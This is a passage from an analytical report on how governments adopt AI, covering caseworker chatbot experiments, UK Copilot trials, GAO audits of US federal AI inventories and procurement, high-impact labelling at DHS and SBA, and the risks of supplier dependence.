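| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Even a poor chatbot therefore helps on average with hard questions, because caseworkers get so few of them right on their own that wrong suggestions do little harm. But on easy questions, a chatbot that is right three-quarters of the time makes caseworkers less accurate. The figure for easy questions is rough because it comes from only four questions. The calculation also assumes that caseworkers respond to a wrong suggestion the same way however good the chatbot is overall, which fits what the researchers found.

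Caseworkers had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their agreement rate did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality, so they trusted bad chatbots too much and good ones too little. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right.

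Gosciak and colleagues call this second problem an "AI underreliance plateau". They suggest chatbots could quote the relevant policy word for word, so caseworkers can check it. That seems better than encouraging trust, which would also lead caseworkers to accept more wrong answers. But checking takes time that busy caseworkers may not have.

The experiment probably overstates the harm a wrong suggestion would do in an office, where a caseworker could look up the rule. The researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools. On the other hand, the caseworkers did not have to write prompts or find the useful part of a long answer. More than a third of them failed an attention check, but excluding them gave similar results. The participants advise applicants, whereas government officials decide the claims and usually know this one programme better.

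### What trials of office assistants measured

From September to December 2024, the British government tried an AI assistant on a much larger scale, giving 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into programs such as Word and Outlook. *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* (Werner, 2025) reports that users estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. People often misjudge how long a task would have taken without a tool, so these estimates are better evidence that users liked Copilot than that they got more done.

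The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) set out to examine the tool's risks and benefits, and which groups of staff gained most. The department gave out 1,000 licences, mainly to volunteers, but chose 30% of the participants at random, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. About 300 people agreed to let the department analyse their data. Volunteers tend to be more enthusiastic about a new tool than their colleagues, and people who agree to share their data may be even more so.

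Copilot saved most of these users some time, particularly on written work, but some other tasks took longer with it. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the evaluation found no evidence that the time saved improved productivity. Staff may have spent that time on work the evaluation did not measure, or it may have been too scattered to use.

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Universal Credit, held its own trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 3,549 staff from October 2024 to March 2025. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), draws on 1,716 survey responses from users, a comparison survey and interviews. The department's three key measures were time saved each day, job satisfaction and quality of work.

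Those are reasonable measures for deciding whether to renew a licence, but they do not measure capacity. A department could do well on all three without its staff getting better at testing a model, spotting a false statement or negotiating with a supplier. High-quality work might mean that staff had caught Copilot's mistakes, or that Copilot had made few because the material was easy. To tell which, a department would have to plant errors in some of the drafts and count how many its staff found.

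Low-risk tools also build skill only if people keep using them. The caseworkers' organisations in Los Angeles tried a chatbot for 14 weeks. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline over time and that successful adoption needs continuing organisational support. Cohen and Levinthal's condition that people practise a task until they master it may therefore be hard to meet, even when the tool is available every day.

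### Direct evidence on transfer

None of these experiments and trials directly tests whether training staff on low-stakes AI tasks helps them catch errors in high-stakes ones. The lack of such a test is a serious gap in the case for starting with low-risk uses.

In the caseworker experiment, participants' self-reported chatbot use was only weakly associated with how accurately they answered. This hints that everyday use doesn't teach people to tell good suggestions from bad, since frequent users with a chatbot would otherwise have done clearly better. But self-reports can be inaccurate, the sample was small, and frequent users may have differed from others in many ways. The experiment also measured overall accuracy rather than the ability to detect errors.

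Caseworkers also did not become more selective over the 45 questions, since their rate of agreement with the chatbot did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that they cannot learn to be, because the questions were a test, not training. Agencies could reasonably expect more improvement from months of practice in which staff find out when they were wrong.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. An agency could randomly choose some benefits caseworkers to use AI for summaries and drafting, with training, while others waited six months. Both groups would then review the same AI assessments of invented claims, some containing planted errors. Suppose that the group without practice would catch 30% of the errors, and that the agency wants to be able to detect a rise to 40%. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of judgements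 it needs in each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353

This assumes that every judgement is independent, but more careful people will tend to catch more errors. If each caseworker reviews 20 planted errors and the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the experiment needs 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as many judgements, or about 1,700 in each group. That means about 85 people per group and 170 in total, less than 1% of the number who received Copilot in the British trial. The experiment would need more people if colleagues in the same office learned from one another.

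Reviewing invented claims would put nobody's benefits at risk. Agencies have also allowed experiments in sensitive work. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial of an algorithmic tool in child protection, where a wrong decision can do far more harm than in most office work.

The results would be most useful if the experiment included a third group that spent the six months checking real claims under supervision. For example, low-risk practice might raise error detection from 30% to 40%, while the same hours of supervised practice on claims might raise it to 60%. In that case, starting with low-risk uses would build some capacity to check claims, but more slowly than supervised practice would.

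### From one session to several years

An agency can learn things that its individual employees do not. Caseworkers in Los Angeles could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, but their employer could have found out by having an expert check 200 of the chatbot's answers. An hour-long test in which each person has no colleagues, records or authority to change the process cannot show how an agency would respond.

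Organisations can also make individuals' mistakes worse. The bias in Dillon and Tinsley's first study could affect promotions, which Levinthal and March thought already favoured people who underestimate risk. A small bias in one rating could grow over ten years of promotions, although an agency with independent auditors might correct it. The experiments show that the bias exists, but not whether organisations more often amplify it or correct it.

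Short experiments also measure boredom poorly. An official who checks 45 AI suggestions while researchers watch may be much more alert than one who has checked 40 a day for a year and found almost nothing wrong. Practice should make officials better at finding errors, but they may stop looking after long stretches without any.

An agency could measure the combined effect by giving offices an AI tool at different times, in random order, and planting a few errors in everyone's work each quarter. If staff in offices that had used the tool for two years caught more errors than staff in offices that had just started, experience would be building the skill that high-stakes uses require. If they caught fewer, the agency would need to correct the problem before giving those staff claims to check.

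## Audits and inventories of AI in government

Most experiments last from an hour to a few months, but an agency can learn over years. A 2020 executive order and a later law require US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and auditors have begun to examine how agencies buy and control it. If early uses build capacity, agencies that have used AI for several years should now handle high-impact systems better.

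Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is a rise of 105%, although FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* puts it at 70%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent count based on the government's data file, finds that 445 of the 3,611 uses, or 12%, are high-impact. In 2024, roughly 16% of uses carried the Biden administration's similar labels. High-impact uses have therefore grown in number, but more slowly than the rest.

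### How agencies buy AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security (DHS) and Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. GAO staff read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce. They chose Defense and DHS partly because they were relatively experienced at buying AI, so any benefit of experience should be visible there.

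Officials at all five agencies said they had too little access to technical experts such as data scientists and software engineers. One of the 13 purchases, VA's Automated Decision Support, helps assess veterans' benefit claims, the kind of work that low-risk uses of AI are supposed to prepare an agency for. The project's staff struggled to write criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical expertise. They also found that VA's standard contract language on security did not adequately protect veterans' information.

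VA leaders told GAO that a contract under the normal federal rules can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval. Many agencies therefore struggle to move from a pilot to full use before the technology changes. Agencies can avoid the delay by buying through an existing contract, but they then have less say over the terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI tool this way that helped communities plan for natural disasters, and the contract did not allow FEMA to require the supplier to test the tool after the award. More experience with AI would not have spared FEMA the choice between a contract that came too late and one without an important safeguard.

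Agencies sometimes get AI they did not request. For example, the supplier of GSA's software for tracking building and equipment maintenance added a customer service chatbot. This chatbot is probably harmless, but suppliers could also add AI to software for managing benefit claims or police records. An agency can't make sure its first uses of AI are low-risk if suppliers decide where to add it.

The agreement among all five agencies is weaker evidence than it seems, because GAO collected officials' complaints, kept those that came up at most of the agencies, and then checked whether the others had the same problems. Officials are also unlikely to deny a shortage of experts when an auditor asks about it. GAO picked the 13 purchases for variety, so they cannot show how common any problem is across the government. The specific incidents are better evidence because each describes something an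 agency tried to do and could not.

### Lessons that nobody wrote down

GAO examined AI purchases at four agencies and found that none systematically recorded what it had learned from them. OMB had told agencies to share such knowledge through an online collection run by GSA, but the agencies' own policies did not require staff to record it. Officials at all four agencies said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI.

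VA had paid for a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, so that crisis staff could respond. In January 2023 it retired the tool before putting it into full use, because the improvement over existing methods did not justify the extra cost. The stage gate worked as it should, but VA recorded no lessons, although several of its other AI projects on suicide prevention could have used them.

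FEMA's staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier about these concerns but kept no record of them. FEMA continued with the same supplier for another year, and because staff had not recorded the concerns, colleagues elsewhere could have relied on the model without knowing its weaknesses. By February 2026, FEMA had retired the system.

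The staff on these projects probably remember a good deal of what they learned, even without writing a report. But colleagues in other offices benefit only if they happen to talk to them, and the agency loses that knowledge when they leave. This limits how far the absorptive capacity Cohen and Levinthal describe can build up across an agency.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared OMB's guidance with ten challenges that experts had identified in protecting privacy when using AI. The guidance gave direction on two of them, including the need for better staff skills, but did not fully address the other eight.

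All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons, and DHS planned to change its guidance by July 2026. GAO's finding describes the policies in force in September 2025, so agencies may have improved since then.

### Who met the April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to apply its minimum practices to high-impact AI uses or end those uses. The Biden administration had issued similar requirements in March 2024, so agencies had effectively had two years to prepare. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. For eight of them, the table shows their responses and public updates alongside the number of AI uses they had reported for 2025.

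| Agency | All AI uses | High-impact uses | Position soon after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | Reported its practices for all 90 deployed high-impact uses |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | No public update |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | No public update |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| State | 60 | 3 | Retired one and gave no details of an appeal process for the other two |
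| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | No public update |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 29 | 2 | Relabelled one and had not met all the requirements for the other |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | Had not finished the independent review or the monitoring plan |

VA also withdrew or retired four high-impact uses, which exempted them from the requirements. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet them. Those decisions suggest the deadline had some effect, although the agencies did not say whether the uses they stopped were important.

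NASA had 424 other AI uses and only one high-impact use, yet it had not completed the review. This suggests that practice on other uses does little to prepare agencies for the high-impact deadline. VA had only 152 other uses but reported practices for all of its deployed high-impact systems, which fits the view that agencies learn to handle high-impact AI mainly by working on it. But the Department of Justice had 114 high-impact uses and posted no update, so the pattern is far from consistent. VA's reporting may also have been easier because it could give much the same answers for dozens of similar hospital tools.

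Some of the missing updates may have had little to do with skill, since a partial government shutdown had limited DHS's operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings did not think the shutdown excused the delay, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

### Correction or avoidance

An agency that relabels a use as not high-impact may be correcting a mistake or avoiding work. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses, Copilot Studio and Microsoft 365 Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Office assistants are a typical low-risk use, so this looks like a correction. The Environmental Protection Agency's relabelling of its records management system was probably a correction too. But the risk of a general-purpose assistant depends on what staff ask it to do, and a single label for the whole product gives little information about that.

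The changes at DHS are harder to defend. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes the update DHS finally posted in July. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a tool that lets travellers confirm their identity on a mobile device, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard details it had already entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. Pilot status can exempt a system from the minimum practices. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress".

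Other changes in the same update look more honest. DHS explained in writing why it had downgraded a database of visa applicants, arguing that officers used it only as a search tool. It also raised one airport screening tool to high-impact. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who criticised much of the update, took this as a sign that reclassification can work.

Most of the changes lowered the label, but this is weak evidence of avoidance. OMB presumes that whole categories of AI are high-impact until an official decides otherwise, so even an honest review would mostly lower labels. Comparing how often agencies set the presumption aside is more useful. Across the government, agencies exempted 110 uses and kept 445 as high-impact, an exemption rate of about 20%. In January, DHS had exempted 46 of its active uses and kept 51, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth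 within Homeland Security*, a rate of 47%. DHS may have more tools that trigger the presumption but don't make decisions, such as those that search biometric records. It could also be applying a looser standard.

FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services exempted 13 uses from the high-impact category and kept only two in it. One of the department's tools sorts reports about the safety of children who have left its care after arriving in the country without a parent. In 2024 the department said that AI would recommend which reports to deal with first, and it counted the tool as affecting safety. The 2025 entry for what appears to be the same tool mentions only extracting information and checking that forms are complete, and the department ruled it not high-impact. That label may well be right if the department removed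 the recommendations from the tool, but if it removed them only from the description, a child's case could still wait because software ranked it low.

The clearest disagreement over whether a use of AI is high-impact is between the Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans, and its inspector general. In January 2026 the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although the model could flag a loan as fraudulent. The inspector general thought it was, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). The pilot was also missing from the agency's inventory. The SBA accepted the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

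Both correction and avoidance are therefore probably happening, and the evidence of avoidance is strongest at DHS and the SBA. The rules make avoidance easy, because an agency that decides a use is not high-impact no longer has to document its safeguards. Inspectors general could check these decisions independently by picking 30 of the 110 exempted uses at random and judging each one from scratch. If they agreed with all 30 exemptions, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on wrong exemptions at about 10%, or 11 of the 110.

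The rules at DHS became weaker in one important respect in September 2026, when a revised directive took effect. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the directive allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, but it lets the officer exempt a system from the department's own safeguards without relabeling it. Bowman objects that a waiver needs no independent review and has no expiry date, and that DHS does not have to tell Congress or the public about it.

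The directive also requires DHS to share its AI models and code across the department and the rest of the government. This could spread the kind of lessons GAO found missing. Bowman points out that another office might then use a model for a purpose that DHS hadn't considered when it assessed the model's effects on privacy and civil rights. Horizon's branch accounts became dangerous in much the same way, when the Post Office used them as evidence to prosecute subpostmasters.

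### What a completed form proves

Since May 2025, ICE officers have used an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. The January 2026 inventory showed that ICE had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring plans and had no adequate fail-safe or way for people to appeal. A later version states that ICE has set up sufficient monitoring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). That version gives no monitoring results or error rate. It also states that ICE does not test or evaluate the matching models because another part of DHS operates them.

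A reader can therefore learn that ICE has changed its answer, but not how often the app identifies the wrong person. Reviewers of the DHS inventory have also reached different conclusions because an entry can be complete and still be of little use to someone trying to judge the system. In February, GAO found that the inventory contained the required information. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and ICE had not met even minimal standards of transparency.

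Blank entries are also hard to interpret. For each of the safeguards it tracks, AI Analytics found no answer for about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses. Some of the systems were not yet in use, and some agencies filled in their answers later, so a blank does not mean that an agency had done nothing about a safeguard. VA had 215 high-impact uses and added the sections on safeguards only around the deadline. If the government's file still contained VA's earlier version, VA would account for about two-thirds of the blanks.

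Agencies reported completing testing before deployment for 45 (35%) of the 127 uses for which they gave an answer. For appeals, they gave an answer for 128 uses and said that 34 of these did not need an appeal process or could not have one. Of the other 94, only 16 (17%) had one in place. Appeals therefore seem to be further behind than testing, as one would expect if agencies had gained most of their experience on uses such as drafting and search. Staff can learn to test software from these uses, but they rarely involve a decision that someone could appeal.

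Even the number of systems in use is uncertain. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) says that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 uses. AI Analytics counts 1,480 in the same inventory, with 1,040 deployed and 440 in pilots. The difference of 338 equals the number of entries that AI Analytics does not place in any of its four stages of development, so the higher count probably includes entries with an unclear status.

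Public AI inventories omit some systems and wrongly include others. EconoTimes reports that an earlier audit by the DHS inspector general found 66 uses that the department had left off its public inventory without formally justifying the omission. In 2024 GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses DHS did list was not AI. Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, told Congress that VA had still not carried out a 2023 recommendation to correct missing and inaccurate information in its inventory.

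Audits find omissions better than inventories do, because auditors can ask for contracts and internal lists. But these audits mostly check whether an agency has a policy, a board or a completed assessment. They do not test the agency's model on a sample of cases and count the mistakes. An agency could therefore pass even if its system wrongly flagged thousands of people, or fail even if its system worked well.

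### What became of the pilots

The SBA has used AI since at least 2021, when it introduced a machine-learning tool, since dropped, to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. In 2024 its internal inventory listed 21 AI uses. By March 2025 it had ended or paused some of them and had never deployed the rest. Officials said they paused uses to check them against new executive orders and the priorities of new technology chiefs. The agency's chief information officer had changed several times in early 2025.

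An agency learns very little about whether a technology works from a pilot that stops because its sponsor has left. By September 2026 the SBA still had no final AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no process for identifying high-impact uses. It was also running the Palantir pilot, which targeted the same kind of loan fraud as its 2021 tool. After five years of trying AI, the agency evidently still lacked the means to control it. Other agencies may have learned more, because the SBA is small and its leadership changed unusually often.

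The agency also described its AI governance more favorably than its inspector general did. In April 2026, officials told GAO that an AI governance council was taking part in pilots. In September, the inspector general reported that the AI governance board had not yet met. The council and the board may be different bodies, but the contrast is a good example of isomorphic mimicry, or control that exists mainly on paper.

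Britain also struggles to judge which projects are worth extending. Its public sector spends more than £26 billion a year on digital technology and employs nearly 100,000 digital and data professionals. Yet the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee finds that poor data on this spending prevents the government from making informed decisions or holding anyone to account. The official plan for digital government also lacks overall measures of success. If the government does not know what a pilot cost or was supposed to achieve, it has little basis for deciding whether to extend it.

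The committee also criticises optimistic claims, such as a supposed saving of £45 billion a year from digitisation, and warns that they encourage civil servants to believe over-optimism will be rewarded. Managers could then gain from sounding confident before they had any of the successes that Levinthal and March thought made people overconfident.

Some agencies have quickly moved beyond office tasks. An official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and conducts medical research, said that NIH used AI in 2025 mainly to make individual staff more productive, but a year later was focusing on applications built for specific purposes. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, also reports that NIH is building shared tools to apply its data and spending rules to those applications. Supporters of starting with low-risk uses hope agencies will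 progress this way. However, the official did not say that the first stage had made the second safer, and a research application may do little harm if it fails.

The Library of Congress has found that running pilots takes capacity. It gives staff a protected environment to try AI and a good deal of support, and it often gets more proposals than it can handle. It has created a role for the routine work of keeping these experiments running. Each small project still needs few resources, but fifty of them can occupy the same handful of experts an agency needs for a large one.

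### Fewer people to check more systems

Agencies have been adding AI while planning for smaller technical teams. VA reported 40 uses of AI in 2023, 229 in 2024 and 367 in 2025. In its 2026 budget request, it proposed cutting 931 full-time equivalent IT posts, which it explained partly by a shift towards automation. VA also told GAO that it struggled to hire and train people with expertise in generative AI, partly because private companies wanted the same people.

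Some of those posts may have involved old systems that VA planned to retire, and a budget request only proposes cuts. But Canada's government cut its pay advisers on much the same reasoning before Phoenix failed. VA would be safer if it reduced its staff only after the new systems had worked for some time.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because the department, short of staff, no longer had the resources. He would let AI work alone only with minimal access to other systems, a good framework for managing risk and continuous monitoring of the network. These conditions are sensible for a security tool, but they would do much less for someone whose loan application an AI had wrongly rejected, because network monitoring doesn't show whether a decision about a person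 was right.

Officials at other agencies disagree with Rojas. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that people should stay involved. The disagreement also matters for the labels, because many exemptions from the high-impact rules depend on human review. DHS exempted a tool that finds addresses for immigration enforcement, and that exemption is easier to justify if officers checked each lead before acting.

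Suppose each officer on a team checks 30 leads a day and spends ten minutes on each, or five hours in total. If a third of the officers leave, the others each have 45 leads to check and less than seven minutes for each. The software is the same, and the agency has no obvious reason to change its label. But the officers will be more likely to accept the software's output, which may become a principal basis for the decision despite the label. An agency that exempts a tool because people check its output should therefore reassess the tool whenever it cuts the number of checkers.

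### Where early work did help

The best example of learning in GAO's sample is Maven, a Defense Department programme that uses AI to find possible military targets in images, which people then assess. The department started it without clear written requirements to get the technology quickly, so it could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries it needed. Officials have since added performance measures and clearer terms on data rights to later contracts. They also gave several suppliers small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones, and brought together engineers, testers and security experts to advise on decisions.

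Maven shows that an agency can learn from its early mistakes, but it did not start with low-risk work. Its staff learned about finding targets by working on that task, and they limited the early risk partly by keeping the contracts small. This is evidence for working in stages on the real task. It is stronger evidence about buying AI than about safety, because GAO did not examine how often Maven's models misidentified what was in an image.

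USAi, a GSA platform that offers chatbots to federal agencies, is closer to what supporters of low-risk-first adoption have in mind. GSA reused contract terms that had worked in its earlier AI purchases, and it tested several models for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts. It also chose to pay by use instead of buying a licence for every employee, because it expected most to use the chatbots only occasionally. GSA was able to apply lessons from one AI purchase to another, but the later purchase was also for fairly low-risk work. Its experience of comparing models would probably help an agency that wanted AI for benefit claims, but that agency would still have to learn how to test decisions about claimants.

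Medical AI at VA should be the most promising place to look for safe high-impact use. VA uses AI tools daily to help review colonoscopies and breast exams and to help detect seizures. It reported having safeguards for all of its deployed high-impact uses by the deadline. But the inventory does not record how many cancers doctors found or missed with or without the tools. Hospitals also have long experience testing new equipment and checking one another's diagnoses, so good results might come more from medical practice than from anything VA learned from office AI.

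VA could test whether experience with office AI helps doctors catch an imaging tool's mistakes. It could compare hospitals that had used AI for office work for several years with similar hospitals that had not, when both introduced the same imaging tool. If doctors at the experienced hospitals caught more of the tool's mistakes, that would be evidence that the experience carries over, which the inventories do not provide. If there was no difference, VA would have good reason to spend its training time on the imaging tool itself.

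## Where AI differs from earlier government software

Past IT failures are a good guide to AI only if the same causes still apply. Those causes were rigid procurement, difficult integration, lost expertise and ignored warnings. AI makes some of them worse and others easier to deal with. A new difficulty is that AI software may change while an agency is still learning to use it.

### Contracts for a product that keeps changing

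An ordinary payroll system runs the same code until somebody changes it. Suppliers sometimes make changes that nobody ordered, as one did to Universal Credit's software in April 2014, but with AI such changes are routine. An agency that uses a model over the internet gets whatever version the supplier is running, and suppliers retire old versions.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google's own researchers, tested how consistently AI models answer easy questions. In the summer of 2026, the researchers used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose the questions. Google retired the model before they could test it and sent its users' requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash instead. An agency that had approved the older model at one stage gate would have started the next stage with a different one.

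A model's accuracy depends on its settings as well as its version, so a contract that names only the version does not guarantee a level of accuracy. One setting controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. On the study's questions, 2.2% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were wrong at a high setting and 5.1% at a low one. The low setting uses less computing, so a supplier could switch to it to save money and more than double the errors without changing the product's name.

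A contract could require notice of any change to the model or its settings, and a period in which both the old and new versions are available. The agency would then need to test again, because finding no serious errors in 3,000 cases with the old version doesn't show that the new version's error rate is low. If the agency has kept those cases and the correct answers, it can rerun them in about a day. It also needs the right to run these tests, which GAO found FEMA lacked for one of its AI tools.

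### Free offers

Agencies can now start using AI for almost nothing. In 2025 the Trump administration announced agreements with technology companies to sell AI to agencies at a discount. Anthropic offered its Claude models for $1 a year per agency, and the Department of Health and Human Services accepted, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares these deals with an offer Microsoft made in 2021. After cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran, the company promised the government $150 million in technical services and a free security upgrade. According to an earlier investigation by ProPublica, the nonprofit newsroom where Dudley works, Microsoft's consultants installed the upgrade and trained staff to use it. The upgrade was free for up to a year, after which agencies needed a licence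 with a retail price nearly 60% higher than the one many of them had. The Department of Defense had resisted that licence for years because of its cost, but it and many civilian agencies began paying for it when the trial ended.

Former Microsoft salespeople said they had expected this, because switching to a competitor would be cumbersome and costly. They had also advised agencies to drop competitors' security products to save money. Microsoft replied that it had acted on an urgent request from the administration, and that agencies had no obligation to buy and could use other suppliers. Both accounts could be accurate, since an agency can come to depend on a supplier it has no obligation to use.

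The price of AI could rise much more steeply. The OECD's estimate for Australia's pilot works out at about $360 per person per year. At that price, an agency with 50,000 staff that started out paying $1 would pay $18 million a year.

A free offer, combined with the advice to start with low-risk uses, can lead an agency to choose the supplier for its most serious use of AI without comparing suppliers for that task. The agency might pick a chatbot for drafting because it is free, and two years later give the same supplier its claims work because staff already know the product. Lewis sees a precedent in cloud computing, where early choices tied many agencies to a single supplier and still limit them today.

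### When the supply stops

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop at once, while the Pentagon had six months to do so.

The effects depended on how agencies were using Claude. About 100 engineers at the Treasury had used it for coding, and a spokesman told FedScoop that they had moved to other tools easily. The federal personnel office was still trying it out and said the change should not affect its work. NASA had one Claude-based chatbot in a pilot and another planned, and it had no obvious replacement for Claude.

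A system designed to work with several AI models can switch between them quickly, but the new model may not be as good. The State Department's internal chatbot, which thousands of staff used for summaries and translation, was designed this way, so the department could replace Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. TechRadar reported early problems, and The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* described GPT-4.1 as outdated.

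Some agencies may not have known how much they depended on Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs used it inside another company's cybersecurity tool, which ran on Amazon's cloud. Claude did not appear in the Treasury's public inventory of AI uses. The Department of Health and Human Services told its divisions to work out which of their systems relied on Anthropic and what could replace them.

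A federal court paused the order on 26 March, and GSA then made Anthropic's products available to agencies again. The interruption does not seem to have done much harm, mainly because the known uses were mostly low-risk. This favours starting with such uses, because agencies could discover their dependence on a supplier when an interruption affected drafting and coding, rather than when thousands of people were waiting for benefits decisions.

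A second interruption came with almost no warning. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It switched both off for every customer, while its older models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day.

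It is unclear whether the June suspension disrupted any agency's work. On 26 June the government let more than 100 institutions use Mythos 5 again. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reports that these included government agencies, but names none whose work had stopped. In *Total Recall*, the research firm Forrester thought the models were too new for most organisations to have built much on them. The June suspension therefore shows how quickly a model can become unavailable, but the February order is better evidence of how agencies cope with losing one.

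Agencies can't easily estimate the chance of another suspension. In a letter of 26 June, the Commerce Secretary reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The administration has since adopted a framework for the most advanced models but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is uncertain even which models the framework covers.

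For a benefits agency, a suspension of less than three weeks could cause delays for months. An agency that decides 10,000 claims a day with AI, but could decide only 2,000 without it, would build up a backlog of 88,000 claims over the 11 working days of the June suspension. If it could then decide 1,000 more claims a day than it received, clearing the backlog would take another 88 working days. Having a second model already tested would avoid most of the delay. So would keeping more caseworkers, but AI is often supposed to cut staffing costs.

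### Whether AI that writes software breaks the pattern

AI could also remove some of the obstacles that caused earlier projects to fail. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

AI coding agents might have eased the shortages of engineers that held back HealthCare.gov and Universal Credit, and made it cheaper to build the functions that Phoenix lacked. An agent could also read a 40-year-old payroll program whose authors have retired, describe its rules, write tests for them and draft a replacement.

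Cheaper software might also improve procurement. An agency could build a rough version, watch people use it and replace it with a better one, instead of committing to requirements in a contract before it understood them. If that worked, AI would help with procurement, integration and the shortage of engineers, and predictions based on earlier projects would be too pessimistic.

Lewis replies that AI speeds up only part of the work while approvals by several offices, old systems and paper records still hold up the rest. How much that matters depends on how much of a project's time goes into software. Let s be the share of the time spent writing and testing it, and suppose AI makes that part k times as fast. The project then takes this fraction of its original time:

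(1 − s) + s/k

If programming takes 40% of a five-year project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 3.2 years (0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time). Even with instant programming, it would take three years. If programming takes 80% of the time, the same tenfold improvement shortens the project to 1.4 years.

In several of the earlier cases, programming was not the main obstacle. Robodebt was simple to program but unlawful, and Canada needs its unions' agreement to simplify its pay rules. An AI agent could list every rule in the old system and might give good advice on which to keep, but it could not agree to the changes on the unions' behalf.

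Lewis also warns that suppliers may move an old system to technology that is itself decades old and sell the result as "AI-ready". An agency with no in-house technical staff would struggle to notice. AI may therefore reduce the number of programmers an agency needs, but the agency would still need people who can judge the work. Agents have improved since Lewis wrote in January 2026, which weakens doubts about what AI can build but does little to change who has the authority to change a rule.

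The optimistic case is based on what agents can do in general, and it needs measured results from real government systems. The Treasury's engineers could change tools, but their experience doesn't show how much faster they worked or how many faults they introduced. A payroll department could run a good test at modest cost by having agents rewrite one part of its old system, feeding five years of pay records through both versions, and counting the employees whose pay differed. Each difference would mean that at least one version was wrong. Pay advisers would have to decide which, so the department would need to run the test before cutting their posts.

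### Errors that come and go

The crash of HealthCare.gov was obvious, and outsiders could work out the cause of Robodebt's errors because it applied a fixed rule. A language model's errors can be much harder to trace, because it may answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

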